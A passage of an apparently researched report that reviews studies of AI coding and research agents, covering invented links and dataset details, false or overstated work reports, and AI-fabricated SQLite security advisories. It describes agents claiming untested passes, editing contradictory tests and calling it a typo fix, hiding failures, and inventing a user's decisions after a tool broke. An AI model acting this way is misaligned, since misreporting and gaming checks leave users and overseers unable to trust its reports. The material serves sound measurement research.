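The best evidence on invented links comes from models with web search that answer research questions. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten such systems. They classified a link that did not open as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page, and as stale if it had one.

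Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links did not open, and 3.0% to 13.3% met the definition of invented. The share of failed links that were invented also varied widely. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes long reports, did not open, but most of those pages had once existed. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any page that failed to open. Rao and colleagues think these models may not have taken the links from their search results, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm this.

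Longer research did not make links more reliable. The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that made a single search. Most of that difference comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%.

A missing archive copy is weaker evidence that a link was invented than a missing registry entry is for a package, because the archive does not hold every page that ever existed. Some links in the "invented" group are therefore better described as unverifiable. Rao and colleagues still consider their estimates conservative overall, partly because they did not count a page as a failure if it blocked their automatic requests.

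They also gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a preliminary test, a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing flagged links, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken.

The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because the site had a paywall or blocked automated visits. In a sample of these, 89% were live or merely blocked.

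### Invented details in dataset descriptions

People usually find a dataset by searching its title, description and keywords, and a model can rewrite these to make the dataset easier to find. Terrenzi and Ayvaz tested how this affects accuracy in *Faithful or Findable?* (2026), using 996 datasets and 37 search queries whose relevant results people had already identified.

In one setting, a model rewrote the existing metadata without seeing the data. In others, it used both the existing metadata and an automatic summary of the data, worked from the summary alone, or explored the data directly as an agent. The researchers ran the same searches on each version. To measure accuracy, a model split the new text for 150 of the datasets into separate claims, and a model judge compared each claim with the evidence available in that setting.

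The table gives the results for keyword search. The search score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant datasets appear near the top of the first ten results. The remaining claims in each row are partly supported.

| Metadata | Search score | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.449 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
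| Rewritten from the original alone | 0.478 | 52.8% | 5.2% | 33.4% |
| Rewritten from the original and a data summary | 0.464 | 81.5% | 0.6% | 12.4% |
| Written from the data summary alone | 0.336 | 70.1% | 0.6% | 24.1% |
| Written by an agent with access to the data | 0.349 | 64.6% | 2.0% | 23.8% |

The version with the most unsupported claims gave the best search results. In this report's terms, about 5% of its claims were fabricated and a third were unverifiable. Terrenzi and Ayvaz suggest that some of the added details helped because they matched people's search terms. Adding a summary of the data kept about half of the improvement in keyword search and made the text much more accurate.

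But the improvement was small and was measured on only 37 queries. With a search method that compares meanings instead of keywords, the score rose from 0.563 to 0.577, and some other measures of search quality fell slightly.

The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable either. The judge checked the first rewrite against the original metadata alone, so it could mark a claim as lacking evidence even if the claim was true of the data. The agent also ran on a different model from the other methods, so its results do not isolate the effect of seeing the data. Still, more than a third of the agent's claims lacked full support, even though both the agent and the judge could examine the dataset.

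## Experiments that compare what agents did with what they reported

Checking an agent's report of its work requires a record of the session that the agent did not write. In the experiments below, researchers ran agents in environments that logged their commands and file changes. Most also ran tests on the finished code that the agents could not see or edit. The researchers could then compare the logs and test results with what the agents reported.

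A pilot experiment in *Truthgate* (2026) illustrates why both an agent's actions and its report matter. It gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, short Python programs with one faulty function each. In the impossible version of a task, an extra test contradicted the existing requirements, so the agent could not pass every test honestly. The environment logged every file change and re-ran the original tests at the end. A label based only on the agent's actions marked nine runs as false claims of success, but in all nine, the agent's report mentioned that it had edited the contradictory test. The agent did not hide a failure in any of the 36 runs.

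The agent mentioned its edit but described it as having "fixed a typo", which would not tell a user that the task was impossible. *Truthgate* counts this as disclosure, though a stricter definition might not.

### A test of 14 agents

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave coding agents a small repository and a one-line instruction. Each repository had a correct way to do the job and a shortcut that only looked finished, and a hidden check could distinguish the two. Parikh tested 14 configurations: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and 11 models in the OpenCode harness. Each configuration had 18 runs, three for each of six scenarios, with nobody approving its steps.

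The scoring used counts and fixed lists of phrases to compare what each agent did with what it said. Anyone can repeat it exactly, but it may miss a claim worded in an unexpected way.

One of the counts covered three faults: claiming that tests passed without running any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files but then saying almost nothing. Most configurations never committed any of these faults, but Gemini CLI committed one in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two.

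Parikh does not break these counts down by fault, and only the first fault is necessarily a false statement. Gemini CLI therefore claimed untested passes in at most five of 18 runs. The difference between the two products is too small to rank them. If both had the same underlying fault rate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

Agents rarely took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Most configurations never did so in 12 runs, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The agents differed much more when a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without pointing out the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without pointing it out in all six replies in OpenCode but in only three of six in Gemini CLI, so what an agent discloses may depend on its harness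 as well as its model.

### Claims of finished work

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the larger job of building other agents. Five models were tested in the Codex harness. In ten "Creation" tasks they built an agent from a written description, and in five "Optimization" tasks they tried to raise an existing agent's benchmark score. The models could test their work on a few visible examples before the researchers ran it on hidden ones.

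The researchers compared each builder's final report with its trajectory, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. They called a report unsupported only if one of these records contradicted it, so the nine unsupported reports contain fabricated claims, not merely unverifiable ones.

| | Creation | Optimization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Runs with a final report | 42 | 19 | 61 |
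| Reports claiming completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Contradicted by the record | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Contradicted by the record | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the nine contradictions were distributed at random among the 61 reports, there would be a less than 2% chance that all of them fell in reports claiming completion. An admission of failure may therefore be weak evidence that the rest of a report is accurate, possibly because such a report makes fewer claims of success that the record could contradict.

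In four of the six contradicted Creation reports, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output for both visible examples, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. This mistake is easy to miss because the trajectory may well contain a successful run of an earlier version.

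Other reports contradicted feedback that the builder had already received. Qwen3.6 said that its web research agent was complete and that all citations led to their sources. In the previous round's feedback, both examples had scored 5 out of 100, with no matching citations. In an Optimization task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test items had scored zero in every round, although it had recorded scores of 36 and 22 for one of them in its own notes.

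GPT-5.5's report described features that existed only in a discarded version of the program. The benchmark had kept the better-scoring third round, but the report described the fourth. A reader would notice the mismatch only by comparing the report with the exact files delivered.

*AgentSWE* also has ten "Editing" tasks, in which builders added features to existing agents. For these tasks, *AgentSWE* checked what the delivered agents reported when they ran, rather than what the builders reported about their work. Of 50 Editing runs, 33 delivered an agent, and 13 of those agents reported an outcome that their own logs or files contradicted. One described a change as applied exactly once when the log showed that it had not been applied at all.

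The researchers ran each delivered agent on six hidden cases and counted it if even one case contained a contradiction. The 13 of 33 agents counted (39%) could therefore have produced as few as 13 false reports in 198 runs, or about 7%. All the delivered agents used the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the result reflects that model's behavior as well as the builders' code.

### A true report based on a weak test

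Many claims of completion in *AgentSWE* were probably wrong but did not count as contradicted. Eleven Creation runs ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. The visible scores gave the agents real, though poor, evidence of success. Wang, Qian and colleagues therefore did not count a report about testing as unsupported just because the agent later failed a hidden case.

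The same distinction applies to "all tests pass". The statement is false if the agent ran no tests or if any test failed. If the agent wrote and ran a test that passed, the statement is true, but the code may still not do what the user asked.

Researchers do not always draw this line in the same place. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment with four coding agents, counted some messages as over-claims because they claimed completion although the code passed none of the hidden tests. In one such case, an agent reported, perhaps truthfully, that its one test passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests.

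In another case, Codex CLI's message opened by saying that both functions were implemented, but also disclosed that its own tests failed because a package was missing. The author counted this as an over-claim because of the opening. Of 15 messages first flagged as over-claims, the author confirmed 13 and overturned two. The author had initially confirmed one of those two as an over-claim, even though it opened by stating that the functions were not implemented. A count of false reports can therefore depend on how much weight the researcher gives to a message's opening relative to the details below it.

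### How much an agent's own tests predict

Two large benchmarks measured how often an agent's own passing tests agreed with hidden tests. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 73 software features to develop, each in two to ten stages. At each stage the agent received a new request and worked on its existing code. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour, but the agent never learned the result.

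| Situation | Stages that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Agent's last test run passed | 52.7% |
| Agent's last test run failed | 45.2% |
| Last test run passed, and the previous stage had passed | 71.3% |
| Last test run passed, but the previous stage had failed | 24.5% |

When an agent's self-test passed, the success rate was only about two percentage points above average. The previous stage's outcome was a much better predictor of success, but in 94.9% of stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

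The first author checked whether the hidden tests demanded things nobody had asked for by examining 60 stages in which the agent had tested every stated requirement and seen its tests pass, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, a written specification stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet. In another 12 that expectation followed from the specifications, and in the remaining 14 from the existing code. The agents had often tested the right feature but expected the wrong result.

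*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that agents reported wrong work as complete, as had earlier studies, including Advani's study of false success. It examined 55,487 pieces of work submitted by ten models. The models worked through chains of 20 requests, and an agent submitted each piece of work when it considered the work finished.

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a clean run, in which the tests passed, gave users almost no information about whether a particular submission was correct. Submissions that followed a clean run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Clean runs preceded 59% of the failed submissions, mostly because clean runs were common. Together, these figures imply that they preceded about 61% of all submissions.

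Testing may still help agents. An agent may find and fix several faults before its last run, and the final result does not show how many. The comparison measures only how well a passing result separates good finished work from bad.

Some of the failures in *BOBA* may also have been caused by the benchmark itself. A model classified the causes of 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 of them to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. No person checked these labels, so they are only indicative.

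The self-test figures from both benchmarks show how often an agent can sincerely report success and be wrong, not how often it is dishonest. A harness that confirms the tests ran would catch an invented test run but miss nearly all of these honest errors.

### Failures that agents explained away

Agents can also make unverified claims about failing tests. In *FEATUREARC*, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. An agent can check whether a failure existed before by running the same test on the code it started with, but agents did so in only 23 of the 321 stages.

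Some of these explanations may have been true. Of all the stages that ended with a failing self-test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, so some of the failures were probably unrelated. But in most cases the agent reported its explanation as fact without having checked it. A reviewer can ask the agent to support a specific claim like "This test was already failing" with a log.

Agents also leave errors unrepaired after finding them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agents checked a complete solution more than 99% of the time, and when a check indicated an error, the error was real in about 93% of cases on average. But the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they had correctly detected. If an agent stops without repairing an error it has found, an accurate report has to mention that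 error.

A report that leaves out such a fault is harder to catch than one that claims a test run that never happened. Every sentence in it may be true, so checking each claim separately may find nothing wrong. To find the omission, a checker has to start from the trajectory, identify the events a user would need to know about, and look for them in the report.

Instructions can affect how an agent reports a failure it has seen. In one version of the *Truthgate* experiment, the prompt placed the tests off limits and told the agent to say so if they could not all pass. The agent reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without the reporting instruction, it said "done" in four of 12 runs, although it disclosed the problem in all four reports. The groups are small, but the result is consistent with Matter's finding that agents fabricated less when they had a clear way to stop and report a problem.

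### Small samples and unusually hard tasks

Finding no faults in a small experiment doesn't rule out a substantial fault rate. If a configuration in Parikh's test had no faults in 18 independent runs, its true fault rate could still be as high as 15%, using a one-sided 95% limit. The corresponding limit is 13% for the 21 *AgentSWE* reports of partial work or failure, and 8% for *Truthgate*'s 36 runs. Showing that a fault occurs in less than 1% of runs would take about 300 runs without one.

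Even these limits may be too optimistic. Parikh's 18 runs repeat six scenarios three times each, so they provide less information than 18 different tasks would. Each scenario also has only one wording, and in other experiments in the same paper, changing a single word could shift models' answers considerably.

Task difficulty also affects the counts, because agents that fail more often have more failures to conceal. An agent that conceals one failure in five will end 16% of its sessions with a concealed failure if it fails 80% of its tasks, but only 1% if it fails 5%. The *AgentSWE* builders averaged 11.2 points out of 100 on the hidden cases in Creation tasks, so they had far more failures to report than an agent making routine changes would.

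Artificial tasks can also change an agent's behavior. An agent given contradictory tests or a planted shortcut may hide a larger or smaller share of its failures than it would in ordinary work, so these experiments cannot show how often false reports occur in practice.

### What developers' own tests found

Broad measures of misbehaviour are a poor substitute for tests of reporting, even though AI companies can run them on far more tasks than most outside researchers can. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags were not a count of false or missing statements, so this result does not show that Astra's work reports were twice as accurate.

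A clean result in a developer's test does not guarantee accurate reports elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the model's safety tests, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises readers to consider the results alongside evidence that the model can recognise tests. A model that suspects it is being tested may disclose that a file is missing but not mention this in an everyday report.

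## What records of real use show about pull requests and work reports

Records of everyday work avoid the problem of agents that behave differently in tests. Researchers have studied two kinds on a large scale: public pull requests and logs of developers' sessions with agents. One study found that 1.7% of agents' pull requests had a description that clearly did not match the code. Another found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of agents' work reports. Both figures can be right because the studies counted different things.

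### Matching descriptions to diffs

Gong and colleagues worked from a public collection of pull requests that five agents submitted to popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. They kept closed requests for common kinds of task, in projects with permissive licences. That left 23,247 requests, too many to read, so they calculated a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

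The scope part measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change. The file-type part measures whether the kinds of file named in the description, such as tests or documentation, appear in the diff. The task-type part measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a clear mismatch, because that threshold agreed best with human labels on 600 of the pull requests.

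Suppose an agent fixes a bug and describes the fix at a sensible length, but also mentions new tests and a documentation page that are not in the diff. The description might score 0.9 for scope, 0.2 for file type and 0.8 for task type:

s = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.27 + 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.59

This is just below the threshold, so the method flags the request. File type has the most influence. The method always flags a request that scores 0 for file type, because the other two parts add up to at most 0.6.

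Suppose another description matches its diff well but says "Closes #418" when the correct issue is #481. The formula does not use the issue number, so correcting it would not change the score. An invented version number, documentation link or security advisory would not affect the score either. The method also cannot check whether "All tests pass" is true. If it treats the word "tests" as a sign that the diff should contain test files, it may lower the score by the same amount whether the statement is true or false.

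The method flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%. The table gives the figures for each agent, along with how many requests the projects merged.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Flagged and merged | Merge rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 8 | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 21 | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 1 | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 80 | 87.2% |
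| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 5 | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 115 | 80.0% |

Copilot submitted about 12% of the requests but received 58% of the flags. Without Copilot, the overall rate would be 0.8%. The agents worked on different projects and tasks, so the table is not a fair ranking. The Claude Code figure is also based on only two flagged requests.

### What was wrong with the descriptions

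Gong and colleagues also read 974 pull requests by hand, including nearly all of the flagged ones, and judged 432 to be partly or wholly misaligned. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed a change that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or placeholder text. Only the first type is clearly fabricated content.

The types of misalignment varied by agent. Most of Copilot's misaligned descriptions (74.0%) included changes that were never made, while most of Codex's either left out changes (41.9%) or contained placeholder text (39.8%).

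The 1.7% figure is probably too low, even for clear mismatches. In the 600 hand-labelled requests, the method missed about 19 of 42 clear mismatches and raised only eight false alarms. For this test, Gong and colleagues counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned, so the 1.7% excludes milder problems.

Two rough estimates correct for the method's errors. If its precision and recall were the same across the whole collection, there would be about 550 clear mismatches, or 2.4%. The second estimate uses the 19 mismatches that the method missed among the 569 unflagged requests in the sample. The same rate among all 22,841 unflagged requests would add about 760 mismatches to the roughly 300 genuine ones among the flagged, bringing the total to 4.6%. Both estimates suggest a true rate of a few percent, but neither is reliable, because the researchers chose the 600 requests in the sample to cover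 a spread of agents, tasks and scores.

### Unfinished drafts and merged mismatches

Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others, a gap of 51.7 percentage points. Most of the gap comes from Copilot, so it is not enough to conclude that reviewers notice bad descriptions and reject them. Projects merged only eight of Copilot's 234 flagged requests. For the other four agents combined, they merged 62% of flagged requests and 82% of the rest.

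Many of Copilot's flagged requests may have been unfinished drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). If an agent opens a pull request with a plan and then stops, the description will mention changes it never made. A project would close such a request however well the agent had described it. Flagged requests also attracted slightly fewer reviews and comments than others, as one would expect of abandoned drafts.

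The link between flags and rejection remained after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change. But they did not adjust for whether the work was finished or how good the code was, so the link is only an association.

Among merged pull requests, flagged ones took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. The figures for each agent cover 112 of the 115 flagged requests that were merged. Those 112 averaged only about 34 hours, so a few very slow merges may account for much of the difference.

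The 115 merged requests matter more than the rejected ones because their descriptions became part of the projects' histories, where a developer or agent may later rely on them to learn why the code changed. Some of the 115 will have been flagged by mistake. Codex submitted 80 of them, and its misaligned descriptions mostly had omissions or placeholder text, so probably only a minority of the 115 describe changes that do not exist.

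Projects also merged about 18,000 requests that the method did not flag. If any of these cite a wrong issue or an invented link, the study could not have detected it.

### Comparison with human authors

People write inaccurate descriptions too, but Gong and colleagues did not score any human pull requests. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared samples of 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people. Pham and Ghaleb converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were, with 1 as the closest match.

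Agents did slightly better on individual commits, where the typical similarity between a commit message and its code change was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. People did slightly better on whole requests, where the similarity between the description and the commit messages was 0.88 for people and 0.86 for agents. The second difference is very small, but Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents are good at describing single steps and weaker at summarising a whole request.

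*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* compared descriptions with diffs and found that agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's on both of its measures of similarity in meaning (0.94 against 0.93, and 0.83 against 0.78). Agents' descriptions therefore seem at least as closely related to the code as people's.

A pull request description can be closely related to the code and still contain a false statement. Pham and Ghaleb compared descriptions with commit messages that the same agent had usually written, so a false claim repeated in both would raise the similarity. To compare commit messages with code, they had a model write a message for each change and measured how closely the real message resembled it, which may favour text that sounds machine-written.

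Gong and colleagues tried to find misaligned pull request descriptions by measuring similarity of meaning. The method flagged 60% of all pull requests, but only 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

### False claims in work reports

Checking a claim such as "the service now starts normally" requires the session log. Several studies use logs from a public collection called SWE-chat. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (*SWE-chat*, 2026) gathered them from GitHub projects whose developers had installed a logging tool and chosen to publish the logs. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions.

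Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat to study the kinds of false or unsupported claims agents make. They had enough evidence to classify 339 of the challenged claims in their catalogue, and they divided these into four categories and 11 subtypes.

| Category | What was wrong | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45 claims) | A quantity | 11 |
| | An action the agent took | 13 |
| | The result of a check | 21 |
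| Misattributed evidence (28 claims) | Where information came from | 3 |
| | Which screen, service or other object the work applied to | 13 |
| | Which version contained the work | 12 |
| Overstated success (235 claims) | The work was less complete than the agent claimed | 110 |
| | The code did not handle a condition it was supposed to | 71 |
| | A partial result served as proof that a feature worked | 56 |
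| Faulty explanations (42 claims) | An unproven cause | 25 |
| | An incorrect technical rule | 17 |

Some claims appear in more than one row. Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims, while only 13 (3.8%) misreported an action, such as an edit that never took place. So in most cases the agent had done real work but was wrong about what the work achieved.

In one example of overstated success, a user could not see all the security findings in a web interface. The agent raised the service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the interface still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect. The diff would have supported a statement that the agent had raised the default, but not the promise that the user would see every finding.

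In another case, a software plugin hung on startup. The agent rebuilt it and tested it with a simple stand-in for the real program it connects to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it "should start normally". When the user tried it with the real program, it hung again. Yang and colleagues suggest that an accurate report would have described the test with the stand-in and added that startup in the real program still needed checking.

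Evidence can also come from the wrong version of the code. One agent pushed a fix for a project's release process and told the user that it was "already on that PR". The project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the fix was on the branch but not in the merged code.

Users had to notice these problems first, so the table probably overrepresents claims that are easy to test, such as whether a plugin starts.

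### How often reports contain a false claim

To estimate frequency, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and selected one work report from each where they could. Excluding unsuitable cases left 435 reports. One author checked each report's claims against the earlier conversation and commands, and another verified the results. The researchers called a claim unfaithful if it was false or went beyond the evidence, but the absence of a test was not enough to make it so.

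They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Accounting only for sampling error, the range is about 33% to 42%. The true share in these reports may be higher, since some claims remained unresolved for lack of evidence.

The 37% figure is a share of reports, and the share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower. Yang and colleagues also tested an automatic checker on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and the checker's error rates imply that about 480 of those claims, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful. With an average of about six claims per report, independent errors at that rate would affect roughly 70% of reports. The actual figure is much lower because errors tend to cluster in the same reports.

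The 37% figure doesn't measure how much harm the unfaithful claims did. A minor error, such as a wrong count of files on a to-do list, counts as much as a wrong statement about which version is running on a live service.

### The cost of sorting a problem out

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of the challenged cases. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, but one in ten cases took more than 32 minutes.

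Those times leave out the gaps between an agent's reply and the user's next message, so they miss much of the time a person spends reading, testing and thinking. They also include repairs to the work itself. For example, the agent that had pushed its changes to the wrong repository had to work out why the pull request had not changed, then connect to the contributor's copy and push the changes there. An honest first report might have saved the user from discovering the problem, but the agent would still have had to push again.

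Some corrections also had to be made in other records. The agent that had reported 14 pending tasks recounted and found 10, but the wrong number was already in a project status file. The agent corrected the file, the correction went into a pull request, and the user then downloaded the updated code.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Excluding the first complaint in each case, the share was still 31%. The software was often still broken at that point, so users may have been unhappy about that as well as the false report.

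### What developers complained about

Tang and colleagues looked at a wider range of problems in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. The sessions came from SWE-chat and a second public collection, which consists mostly of sessions inside code editors. A model searched each session for breakdowns that led the developer to object or correct the agent, and a second pass removed cases without enough evidence. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

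Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes, making it the third most common problem, after breaking a developer's explicit rules and misreading what the developer wanted. In one session, a developer asked an agent to check item by item whether a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent said all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column.

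The percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes. If each came from a different session, these episodes would have occurred in at most 18% of sessions. The method also misses false reports that the developer did not notice or fixed without comment.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of problems per user message fell, while inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of those problems. That share can rise even if false reports become less frequent. For example, if problems fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages and the share involving a false report rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000 messages.

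Command-line sessions also became more common over the period, and inaccurate self-reporting made up a larger share of problems in them (26.7%) than in editor sessions (20.4%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant. The evidence that false reports are becoming a larger share of problems is therefore weak.

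### Why the rates differ so much

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research lab Transluce, analyzed many of the same sessions and shows how much the results depend on the definition. It used a model to judge whether agents had oversold their work, defined as leaving a reasonable user with a materially better impression than the evidence supported. A session counted even if the agent later corrected itself. A case was severe if the conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, for example if the false claim covered untested code that went into live use.

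The model found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, close to Yang and colleagues' figure of 37%. But only 1.8% of sessions had a severe case.

Two of Transluce's examples show the difference between mild and severe cases. In the mild case, an agent listed several things as "Verified working", including a menu link on a page that it could not see without logging in. It had written the code for the link and tested most of the other items. In the severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned feature and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up the user's decisions, wrote them into a file and committed it. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

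Transluce applied the same method to 3,627 of its own sessions and found overselling in 5.7%, with severe cases in 0.1%. The definition of overselling was the same for both collections, so it cannot explain the sixfold difference between them. Transluce's staff may have used different models, set different tasks or given clearer instructions, but the analysis does not separate these causes.

The main figures compare as follows.

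| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Pull requests whose description clearly did not match the diff | 1.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat sessions | Sessions in which the agent oversold its work | 34.7% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat sessions | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
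| Transluce, its own sessions | Sessions in which the agent oversold its work | 5.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Sessions in which a developer objected to an inaccurate report | At most 18% |

The similarity between 1.7% and 1.8% is a coincidence. The 1.7% figure covers both mild and serious mismatches, but only those visible in the diff, while the 1.8% figure covers only severe cases, most of which a diff would not reveal.

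The hanging plugin shows how the studies differ in what they would count. If the agent had submitted the rebuilt plugin as a pull request, the description would probably have matched the diff, so Gong and colleagues' method would not have flagged it. Yang and colleagues counted it because they could see that the test had used a stand-in. Tang and colleagues' method could detect it only because the user tried the plugin and complained. Transluce's definition would probably include it as a mild case, since the agent made a reasonable inference and the user could easily check it.

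The small experiments would probably not have counted this report. Parikh looked for agents that claimed to have passed tests without running any, but this agent had run a test and it had passed. AgentSWE counted only reports that the record contradicted, and it did not contradict this one when the agent wrote it.

Longer tasks also give an agent more to report and more chances to get something wrong. Parikh's tasks were small, so the agents had little to report. The typical Claude Code session in Tang and colleagues' data had five user messages, and some had dozens. An agent with no faults in 18 short runs could therefore still make false claims in a third of its reports on longer work.

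A reviewer who relies on every statement in a report should expect errors in a large minority of reports, if the work resembles the SWE-chat sessions. The rate of severe cases, in which an agent invents a record or hides a serious failure, is much lower, and it is the more useful figure for a reviewer concerned with those cases in particular.

### Who publishes their logs

All of these figures come from people and projects with public records. SWE-chat's contributors are early users of a new logging tool who agreed to publish their sessions, and the collection includes no private company code. About 16% of the sessions in the September 2026 version come from the logging tool's own project. Baumann and colleagues warn that results from the collection may not apply elsewhere.

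The collection misses some failures, because if a user gives up on a session and discards the work, the log may never reach the public repository. These sessions might contain more unfaithful reports than average, but nobody can check. If one session in five were missing, the share of all sessions with an unfaithful report could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%, even if Yang and colleagues' 37% were right for the sessions collected.

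The contributors also watch their agents closely. In Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. Less attentive users would complain less, so a study that counts complaints, such as Tang and colleagues', would find fewer inaccurate reports among them even if their agents' reports were just as inaccurate.

Public pull requests are filtered differently. Gong and colleagues' collection covers projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and excludes requests that were still open. Some developers may also have corrected a description or abandoned a poor change before making anything public.

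The records also cover a narrow and ageing set of models. The pull requests date from mid-2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce checked for overselling, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. The 37% figure is therefore mainly evidence about one company's models in early 2026, used by developers willing to publish their sessions.

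## Documented cases of invented details that got through

Session logs and pull requests show how often agents make false statements, but most of those statements stayed inside one project. In three of the cases below, false or outdated details reached official security databases, a published training dataset and company documentation, and in the fourth, a developer made a decision about an attack that had never happened.

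### False security advisories about SQLite

In late July 2026, dozens of security advisories appeared on a new GitHub page. Many were about SQLite, a database program that many other programs include in their own code. The advisories had CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. MITRE, a US non-profit that helps run the catalogue, had assigned the numbers.

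*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that the National Vulnerability Database quickly rated several of the advisories critical, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds its own assessments to CVE records, agreed. The software company Red Hat gave one advisory 10 out of 10 for severity and lowered the score to 7.6 a day later.

Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, examined six of the advisories in detail. Each described a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Attackers can sometimes exploit such errors to take control of a program. Berger compared the advisories with the source code of the relevant SQLite versions. JFrog also built those versions from the official source and ran each advisory's demonstration with a tool that detects memory errors.

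One advisory placed the error at lines 3555 and 3575 of `json.c` in SQLite 3.41.0, but that version of the file has only 2,706 lines. Berger found the function in question roughly 2,000 lines earlier and saw no memory error in it. The demonstration didn't work either, because SQLite rejected its input as malformed.

The advisory that Red Hat had scored at 10 described two functions in SQLite 3.41.0. The first supposedly released some memory, which the second, `exprComputeOperands()`, then used. But SQLite's developers did not add `exprComputeOperands()` until 2025, so version 3.41.0 does not contain it. The first function is real, but it only returns a number to a list for the program to reuse and doesn't release memory. The demonstration ran normally without crashing.

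The table lists the main problem Berger found in each of the six.

| Severity score | Detail in the advisory | What the source code contains | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
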